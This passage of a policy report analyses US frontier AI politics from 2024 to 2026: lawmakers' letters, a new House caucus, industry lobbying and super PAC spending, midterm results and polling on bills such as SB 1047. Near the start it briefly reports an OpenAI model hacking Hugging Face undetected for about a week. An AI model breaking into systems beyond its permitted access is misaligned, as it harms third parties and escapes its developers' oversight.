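Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to the chamber's leaders on September 15 and called the incidents "warning shots". MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they relied on a review of the OpenAI incident by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk. Members of both parties were therefore citing safety researchers as a source of facts. The lawmakers wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies. According to the letter, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*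 reports, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

Warnings also came from inside the industry. On September 12 Amodei called for slower development of frontier models to leave time for safety work and independent evaluation, and Altman and Musk expressed support. A former Anthropic researcher accused developers of "gambling with our lives". AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The influence of effective altruism donors can hardly explain Altman's support for a slowdown, though an executive may want one for commercial reasons, for example if a rival is ahead.

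None of this persuaded the Republican leadership. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI to write the rules, and wanted any regulation to be a partnership with the industry. Trump called the fears a "hoax". The House then left for its election recess a day early. Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies, which suggests he accepted a need for checks but still did not want a law.

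### The House caucus

On November 19, 2026, Representatives George Whitesides (D-CA), Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) and Don Beyer (D-VA) launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the July incidents as evidence that Congress needed to understand the risks better. The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills, arrange briefings after serious incidents and connect congressional offices with outside experts. This could give advocates with technical knowledge regular access to members outside the relevant committees.

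Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, finds that share notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the co-chairs, 8 of 29 are Republicans. Three of these Republicans represent Utah, where White House pressure had helped stop a frontier bill that spring.

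The caucus has a broad membership partly because its aims are broad. At least three founding members, Khanna, Lofgren and Obernolte, had opposed SB 1047. Greg Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI development, also joined. They can all support "targeted" guardrails without agreeing on what those are. A caucus also cannot advance a bill or issue a subpoena, powers that remain with the committees.

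Advocates gained more direct influence through the November election. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI Act, will join Wiener in the House, and Public First helped both. But Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June, two months after the Mythos announcement. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are resisting a proposed select panel on AI because it could take over part of their work, according to Lau and colleagues.

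### Did standing move the bills?

Advocates may have won stronger laws because politicians had come to respect them, or dramatic events may have both raised the advocates' standing and made their bills more likely to pass. The order in which these things happened helps distinguish the two explanations.

| Period | Advocates' position | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Good access in Washington and abroad | Congress passes nothing |
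| 2024 | Under attack over donors and motives | SB 1047 passes the legislature; Newsom vetoes it |
| 2025 | Weak in Washington; many allies in California | California and New York enact transparency rules |
| January to March 2026 | Still weak in Washington | Utah's bill fails |
| April to July 2026 | Improving after Mythos | Illinois enacts audits; FRONTIER Act introduced |
| August to November 2026 | Members of both parties cite safety incidents and form a caucus | FRONTIER Act still pending; Trahan proposes a stronger version |

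Advocates' standing in Washington is a poor predictor of whether a bill passes. They had their best access in 2023, when Congress enacted no AI safety law, and two state laws passed in 2025, when their position in Washington was weakest. Their standing within a state may matter more, since SB 53 had broad support in California and its backers did not need Sacks's approval.

Events are a better explanation for 2026. Mythos came before both the federal draft and the Illinois vote, and sponsors of both bills cited it. The July intrusion cannot explain the Illinois law, which Pritzker had already signed, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published in June, before the intrusion. But House members gave the intrusion as the reason for their September letter and for the caucus. The caucus is too recent to have caused any of these bills, since it launched on the same day that Trahan released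 her stronger version.

Events did not determine what kind of rule politicians chose. After the same incidents, Trump preferred a voluntary accord, while Trahan wanted to strengthen a statute. Mythos probably made Illinois legislators more willing to act on the audit bill, but advocates had helped shape that bill.

### How weak standing could lead to transparency rules

A legislator who votes for liability or a shutdown duty has to believe that a catastrophe is plausible enough to justify the cost. She usually can't check this herself, so she has to trust someone, and an attack on the advocates' motives can be enough to lose her vote. A transparency rule requires less trust, because she can doubt that AI is dangerous and still think companies should show what they are doing. Developers would then supply the reports, so later arguments would depend less on the advocates' word.

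Ball's view of SB 53 fits this account. He had dismissed the groups behind SB 1047 as doomers, and he doubted that disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. Yet he told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Transformer described SB 53 as designed to carry out independent recommendations "without spooking industry critics".

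The people who promoted the bills have described their choices differently. In 2024 Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill", and Gandhi said that Encode Justice tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". Even before the veto, they evidently did not think they were asking for much. Wiener attributed his amendments to constructive feedback. Calvin came closest to admitting that standing mattered when he decided to keep quiet about the subpoena, but that decision affected how he campaigned for SB 53, not what the bill contained.

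The veto is a simpler explanation for the lighter bill, since even a highly respected sponsor would have needed Newsom's signature. The advocates' weak standing may still have made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the first bill, though nothing he said publicly confirms this.

If weak political standing held advocates back, they should demand more as their standing recovers, and there are early signs of this. Lau and colleagues report that after the midterms the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reports, government power to halt dangerous models, and AI liability rules. In 2024, business groups were among the loudest opponents of liability.

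## Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on American politics since 2024, but not all on the same side. In June 2026, the author of a frontier AI law ran in a New York primary. A network with money from OpenAI's president spent about $8 million to defeat him, and another with money from Anthropic's chief executive spent about $15 million to help him.

### What companies have to disclose

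Companies must report their lobbying of Congress and federal agencies every quarter. Each report gives the approximate total spent, the bills and subjects the lobbyists worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It does not name individual officials or state the company's position on a bill. The total covers all subjects together, so Meta, which also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, doesn't have to show how much it spent on AI.

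OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported spending $720,000 in 2024. Those totals don't have to include work on SB 1047, because companies report lobbying on a state bill to the state. They are also a poor measure of influence, because a meeting with a governor's staff costs very little.

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who their donors are and what they spend for or against federal candidates. Nonprofits face looser disclosure rules. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the industry network Leading the Future, can run "issue ads" without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported that in October 2026 the group was spending about $7 million to promote data centres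 in states including Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, and had about $50 million available. Ohio voters could have seen those ads just before a Senate election in which data centres were an issue. Because the ads promoted data centres rather than a candidate, their cost would not normally appear in totals of spending on candidates.

Federal filings also omit state races, although most frontier AI laws come from the states. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, that had gone to state races by August 2026 (reported in Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

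Even when a super PAC does file, voters may learn little from its name. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-linked committees called Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC among those supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The newspaper describes the committees as largely funded by "pro-AI tech executives", but these two belong to the network that supports stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries mostly ran ads about opposing Trump and seldom mentioned their own industries.

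Double counting can also make large totals misleading. The writer Molly White's database of technology money in elections listed $526.6 million in contributions from the AI and crypto industries. The same dollar can appear as a donor's gift, a committee's income and a committee's spending, so White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding the three together.

### Where the companies stand

AI executives and companies were betting that election spending would let them influence the AI bills in Congress, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a July article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They did not all want the same bills.

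| Company | Position on regulation | Election money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; supported Illinois's audit law; called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 | Its president and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million |
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 and Illinois's audit law | Gave about $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, which may not spend it on elections |
| Meta | Criticised SB 1047; pays for campaigns against state AI bills | Put $110 million into its own super PACs |
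| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047; its founders back a group that wants light national rules | Its two founders gave Leading the Future $25 million each |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It opposed SB 1047, but two years later it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported on September 9. That call is compatible with wanting to override state laws, because a federal law can set mandatory rules and also prevent states from setting stricter ones. Trade groups such as CCIA also want a single set of national rules, but they opposed the mandatory audits in Illinois that OpenAI supported.

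Meta has paid for its own committees instead of relying on a shared one. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills, and then $65 million to two more super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It also promised tens of millions for state races in California.

A company's position on legislation can differ from the political campaigns its executives fund. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in the spring of 2026, while a super PAC funded by its president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the author of New York's frontier law.

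### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national AI standard. It copied the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which uses a very large fund to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesperson. The group supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its largest donors are Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

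Public First launched months later to oppose it. Its co-founder Brad Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First wants stricter rules but has the same structure, with one group for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

Public First Action is a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave it money on condition that the money not be used on elections, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, but it wrongly calls the group a super PAC. Even with the condition, if the gift pays for Public First's policy work and issue ads, it frees other donors' money for campaigns.

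Both networks announce larger sums than election records show. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. In April 2026 it put the total for all its groups at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference is probably money held by its nonprofit, and some may be pledges. Brockman later withdrew a second gift of $25 million.

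The spending figures have a similar gap. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Those figures total more than $117 million, but White's tracker shows only $79 million in spending on House and Senate races by all AI super PACs. Different counting methods would explain much of the gap. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which federal records do not cover, and a network's own total may include issue ads and staff. The larger figures are better for judging how much each side could afford, while the smaller one is better for judging spending on particular congressional candidates.

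### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. He was Leading the Future's first major target. Think Big spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

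Bores lost on June 23, but two facts weaken the result as evidence of the industry's power. The AI money supporting him was almost twice the AI money opposing him. He also finished second to Micah Lasher, who had campaigned on AI safety too, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future's attacks may have caused his defeat, or he might have lost by more without Public First's help.

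The campaign also drew attention to AI, the subject its donors were worried about. The day after the vote, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that industry groups had made AI "a more visible issue for voters". Pepper Culpepper's theory suggests that this leaves business worse off, because business does best when few voters are paying attention.

Leading the Future then lost some of its support. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled his second donation after heavy pressure from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

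Both networks spent much less in the general election. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, $21.3 million of it on the Bores race by Sledge's count. Only 5 per cent of the direct spending he examined in late October had gone to contested general elections. He thinks the networks pulled back because the public had turned against AI. But Leading the Future also had a reason to prefer primaries from the start, because it believed early money did more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

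### The November results

At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won in November (85 per cent), as did ten of the 17 that Public First backed (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled at the time of the count.

The difference mostly reflects which races they entered. A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are sure to win, which also earns some goodwill. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

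The table below covers the contested seats where either AI network spent money. It draws on Sataua's list of the closest races and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and omits crypto money.

| Seat | Network | Side it took | AI money | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
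| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 to $310,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
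| Colorado 8th | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 to $274,000 | Won |

In these seats, Leading the Future won one of four races and Public First won two of four, but the results depend on which seats are counted. White's *Election results* defines competitive races as those rated a toss-up or leaning to one side, and its list omits Florida's 25th District. Without that district, Leading the Future won none of three races and Public First won two of three. Adding Mississippi to the original four seats would add a fifth race for Leading the Future.

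Even this comparison is weak evidence of whether the money worked, because Democrats won six of the seven seats. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. A network that backed Republicans in close races was likely to see them lose, whatever its position on AI. Counting only November results also understates the effect of money spent in primaries. Buckhout, for example, won her nomination after American Mission's ads but lost in November.

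Crypto's election record is poor evidence about the AI networks, though some of the donors are the same. White's total of $250 million combines about $170 million from crypto groups with the $79 million from AI groups. She reports that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money in one race, the Ohio Senate election. Three of the nine losses (Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin's 1st District) involved no AI money on her list. In four others (the Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas), the AI money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside the two main networks. *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (Duong, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its executives gave large sums to both Fairshake and Leading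 the Future.

Supporters of frontier regulation made their clearest gains with Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Rutinel also received $977,000 in primary support from a super PAC that mainly works on AI regulation but is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

### How much went to South Carolina?

AI groups spent more on Darline Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, though published figures range from about $1 million to $4.8 million. Graham, the Republican appointed to her late brother's Senate seat in South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, by 46.7 per cent to 51.1. President Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, so the seat should have been safe for her.

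| Figure | Where it appears | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1.1 million | A site promoting Andrews, late September | One super PAC, before the last month |
| Over $2 million | Daily Caller News Foundation | American Mission alone |
| About $4.1 million | White's list; NDTV Profit | AI money, probably an earlier count |
| $4.5 million | Financial Express | Several pro-AI groups |
| $4.8 million | Sataua; Stan | American Mission and Building the Future together |

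Most of the figures are consistent when separated by committee and date. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives American Mission's share, which leaves somewhat less than $2.8 million for Building the Future, a new super PAC that promotes data centres. White put the total at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election, but Sataua took a figure of $4.8 million from White's tracker less than three hours later, so the lower figure was probably out of date.

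The best estimate is $4.8 million from Building the Future and American Mission combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) incorrectly credits the whole amount to Building the Future, which would leave nothing for American Mission. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* attributes its $4.5 million figure to third-quarter filings, but that quarter ended on September 30 and Building the Future began advertising on October 17, so the figure must include later filings.

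Andrews made the money a campaign issue. She called Graham "Data Center Darline", and *Data Center Darline* (2026), a website promoting Andrews, told visitors that Silicon Valley was trying to buy the seat. We can't tell how many votes this changed. Graham also had $5 million from the main Republican super PAC, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million*, and every Republican faced the same national swing. The argument in South Carolina was also about electricity bills and tax breaks for data centres, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence of whether voters want developers to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors.

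### What money can buy without a win

A super PAC's spending against one candidate can also influence other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. On this view, the $8 million spent against Bores was a warning to anyone else considering a frontier AI bill, and his defeat mattered more than who replaced him.

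Such a warning would probably discourage legislators from sponsoring strict bills more than from voting for bills that reach the floor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hostile campaign would cut a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If she plans only to vote for a bill, along with a hundred colleagues, and thinks her chance of becoming a target is 1 in 50, the threat lowers her expected chance of re-election by 0.2 points. If she plans to write the bill and thinks her chance of becoming a target is 1 in 4, the threat lowers it by 2.5 points.

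Money may also buy gratitude or access, but these are unreliable. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the group's position and stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". He may well have held that view already, since super PACs look for candidates who agree with them.

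Access is most useful to people who want to stop a bill, because persuading a few senators may be enough to block or weaken it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network could use this strategy without most of its candidates winning.

Good experimental evidence from outside AI policy indicates that donations can buy access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. Getting a meeting does not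 mean changing a vote, however, and the donors in the experiment had given to campaigns, whereas super PACs spend independently of candidates.

Fear is harder to measure, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of attack ads has no reason to say so. Some members of Congress were evidently not deterred. Lori Trahan and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and the House AI safety caucus followed in November. But these examples don't show how many others kept quiet. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear voters more than pro-AI spending from now on, and the exit polls offer some support for his view.

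State senates with staggered terms offer a better way to test whether fear of campaign spending deters legislators from sponsoring strict AI bills than comparing funded legislators with others. That comparison is unreliable because the networks choose whom to support and companies spend most where a bill is already moving. In California, half of the senators face election every two years, and the district's number determines which half, regardless of anyone's views about AI. If the spending deters legislators, those about to face election should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills than their colleagues after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with no such gap before. Voters who want regulation would push the same senators the other way, so finding no gap could mean that the two pressures cancelled out. The 2028 elections should provide more data, because Leading the Future says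 it will keep spending and Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, has promised to oppose the candidates Leading the Future backs.

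## Opinion polls, survey experiments and surveys of officials

After the 2026 midterms, Alex Jacquez predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more than AI money. That fear would lead to stricter frontier AI laws only if voters wanted them and cared enough to base their votes on them, and if legislators noticed. Polls mostly measure what voters want and provide very little evidence about whether legislators respond.

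### What Americans favour

Three national polls cover the main ideas in the frontier bills. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* presents a Gallup survey conducted in September 2025, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

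| Poll | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 65%; about right 26%; too much 8% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%; speed 9%; unsure 11% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
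| Verasight | Require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | Support 89%; oppose 11% |
| Verasight | Require independent review of those systems before deployment? | Support 89%; oppose 11% |
| Verasight | Let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk? | Support 80% |

Verasight's disclosure question had no neutral option, so the 89 per cent includes people who had never thought about the subject. A question about whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety did let them say they were unsure, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

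The preference for independent experts may come from distrust of the government and companies. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies.

Support for testing AI does not always mean support for a frontier law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland survey of 2,509 adults by the Program for Public Consultation, found that 78 per cent would require new AI programs to pass a government-designed test and 74 per cent would let the government audit programs already in use. But the questions were about programs that make decisions on matters such as loans, hiring and insurance claims. Someone who wants the government to check a hiring tool for bias may have no view on whether a model could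 help make a weapon.

People also worry about harms that frontier laws do not cover. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, and 33 per cent of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A frontier law might reassure people worried about hacking, but it would not help those who expect AI to take their jobs.

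### Congress or the states

Polls on federal preemption seem to contradict one another. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead. A 2025 poll of more than 1,000 registered voters, commissioned by the trade group TechNet, found that most preferred a national framework to state-dominated regulation, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). But in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, only 24 per cent of 1,001 registered voters chose Congress as the regulator, while 26 per cent chose state governments and 28 per cent chose the industry itself.

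Someone can want Congress to lead without wanting it to stop states from acting. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict oversight of AI, asked about this more directly in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, a week after Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft federal bill. Sixteen per cent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 per cent would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

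The largest group might accept the FRONTIER Act's ceiling, since Congress would then have passed a law, though AIPI presents this result as a defeat for preemption. Only the 20 per cent clearly want states to keep their powers whatever Congress does. The poll is therefore good evidence that people oppose the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which came without federal rules, but only weak evidence that they would oppose a bargain that includes such rules.

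### Three descriptions of SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 in 2024 show how much the description of a bill can matter. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll in which more people opposed it than supported it. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) gives the full wording. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had found more support than opposition. After complaints about its earlier polls, the institute agreed the wording of a third with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

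| | Chamber's poll | AIPI's poll | AIPI's poll with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | August 9–12, 2024; 1,005 likely voters | July 9, 2024; 1,000 Californians | September 13–14, 2024; 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Create a state agency to decide how companies can develop models; fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took no proper precautions | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the Attorney General sue |
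| Argument for | None | Powerful models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | The same |
| Argument against | Companies, investment and jobs would leave | Red tape would hurt innovation and small developers; supporters are "fear mongering" | Harm to open-source AI would concentrate power in the industry |
| Left out | The bill's safety purpose and its $100 million threshold | The threshold, the new state body and the shutdown duty | The threshold, the shutdown duty and the risk of companies leaving |
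| Result | Support 28%; oppose 46% | Support 59%; oppose 20% | Support 62%; oppose 25% |

Supporters led by 39 points in AIPI's July poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's. The polls used different samples in different months, but those differences probably explain little of the 57-point gap. Just before answering the Chamber's question, respondents had also read that AI might create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

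The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill's text on penalties. The wording on the size of the fines was defensible, since a first penalty could exceed $10 million, but a company large enough for the bill to cover was hardly a small start-up. The article also said that the Attorney General could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety and the developer had also ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry best practice. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

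The September poll is the most credible of the three because a critic helped to write it. Even in that poll, support weakened as people learned more about the dispute. After reading further arguments, 54 per cent agreed more with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When AIPI named prominent people on each side, the figures were 48 per cent and 33 per cent.

Much of that decline came from Democrats. At first 68 per cent of them supported the bill, but only 50 per cent sided with its supporters after seeing the names, while the Republican figure fell from 53 to 47 per cent. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House Speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. Democratic voters may have been influenced by them, but the later question also included new arguments and asked which side people agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill.

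### What the November exit poll measured

In NBC's exit poll of November 2026, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" one, giving the widely quoted total of 56 per cent. Reports disagree on what this question covered. Crowell & Moring describes it as AI and data centres, while *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the same percentages for data centres alone. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

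A poll question that combines electricity bills and dangerous models cannot measure demand for frontier safety laws. If 50 of every 100 voters were thinking about electricity bills and six about dangerous models, the result would be 56 per cent. It would be the same if those numbers were reversed, though a legislator deciding whether to vote for compulsory audits would draw very different lessons from the two cases. The question about harm has a similar problem, because a voter who expects AI to destroy jobs gives the same answer as one who expects it to escape human control.

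The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When researchers asked people to give reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

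CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed a local data centre. But people who dislike both may want quite different laws about each.

The 56 per cent also doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues, since a voter can call any number of them "major". A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes.

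In a July 2024 poll, AIPI asked Californians specifically about a frontier bill, SB 1047. If their state representative supported it, 38 per cent would be more likely to vote for that person and 16 per cent less likely, but 47 per cent said it would make no difference. People may well care more now, after the incidents of 2026, but a similar question about a current bill would be much better evidence of this than the exit poll.

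Voters also need to see a difference between candidates before they can vote on an issue. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### Experiments with arguments and policy designs

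A survey experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a question, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. The SB 1047 polls were not experiments, because the Chamber and AIPI questioned separate samples in different months, and the September decline came from asking the same people several questions in a row.

AIPI's 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much policy design can matter. When the alternative was allowing local data centres with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose to ban them. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails. These combined safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers, so we can't tell which of them changed people's answers. AIPI also appears to have asked the same people both questions, and they may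 have adjusted their second answer to fit the first.

Arguments against regulation seem to have less effect when people also hear the arguments for it. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against regulating AI. RCR Wireless reports that 59 to 69 per cent agreed with the arguments against, such as that regulation could stifle innovation, and 77 to 84 per cent agreed with the arguments for. Afterwards, 79 per cent supported government certification of AI programs and 78 per cent supported audits. Support was similar in the Program's 2026 survey, which gave no arguments before its questions on testing and audits.

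Academic experiments have mostly tested other things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint design, in which people choose between two invented proposals. The proposals vary in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. They do not specify what a developer would have to do, so the experiment cannot show whether people prefer a published safety plan to an audit.

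*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and notes that little research examines how people revise their views after hearing arguments about AI risk. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to resemble the electorate, and those who change their minds about how dangerous AI is may not change their minds about which law they want.

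No published experiment seems to randomly vary whether a frontier bill requires disclosure, an audit, a shutdown mechanism or payment for harm, so we cannot say how many voters a sponsor gains or loses by removing audits. The September 2024 poll suggests that endorsements matter, but measuring their effect would require an experiment that shows the endorsers' names to some people and withholds them from others.

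### Do legislators respond?

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in July 2025 matched public opinion. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) report a national survey from that April in which 58 per cent agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. They do not claim that opinion caused the vote. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, and they might have influenced senators more than polls did.

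Newsom went against public opinion when he vetoed SB 1047. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 52 per cent of Californians wanted him to sign the bill and 14 per cent wanted a veto. The other 34 per cent were unsure, which made the veto somewhat less risky politically.

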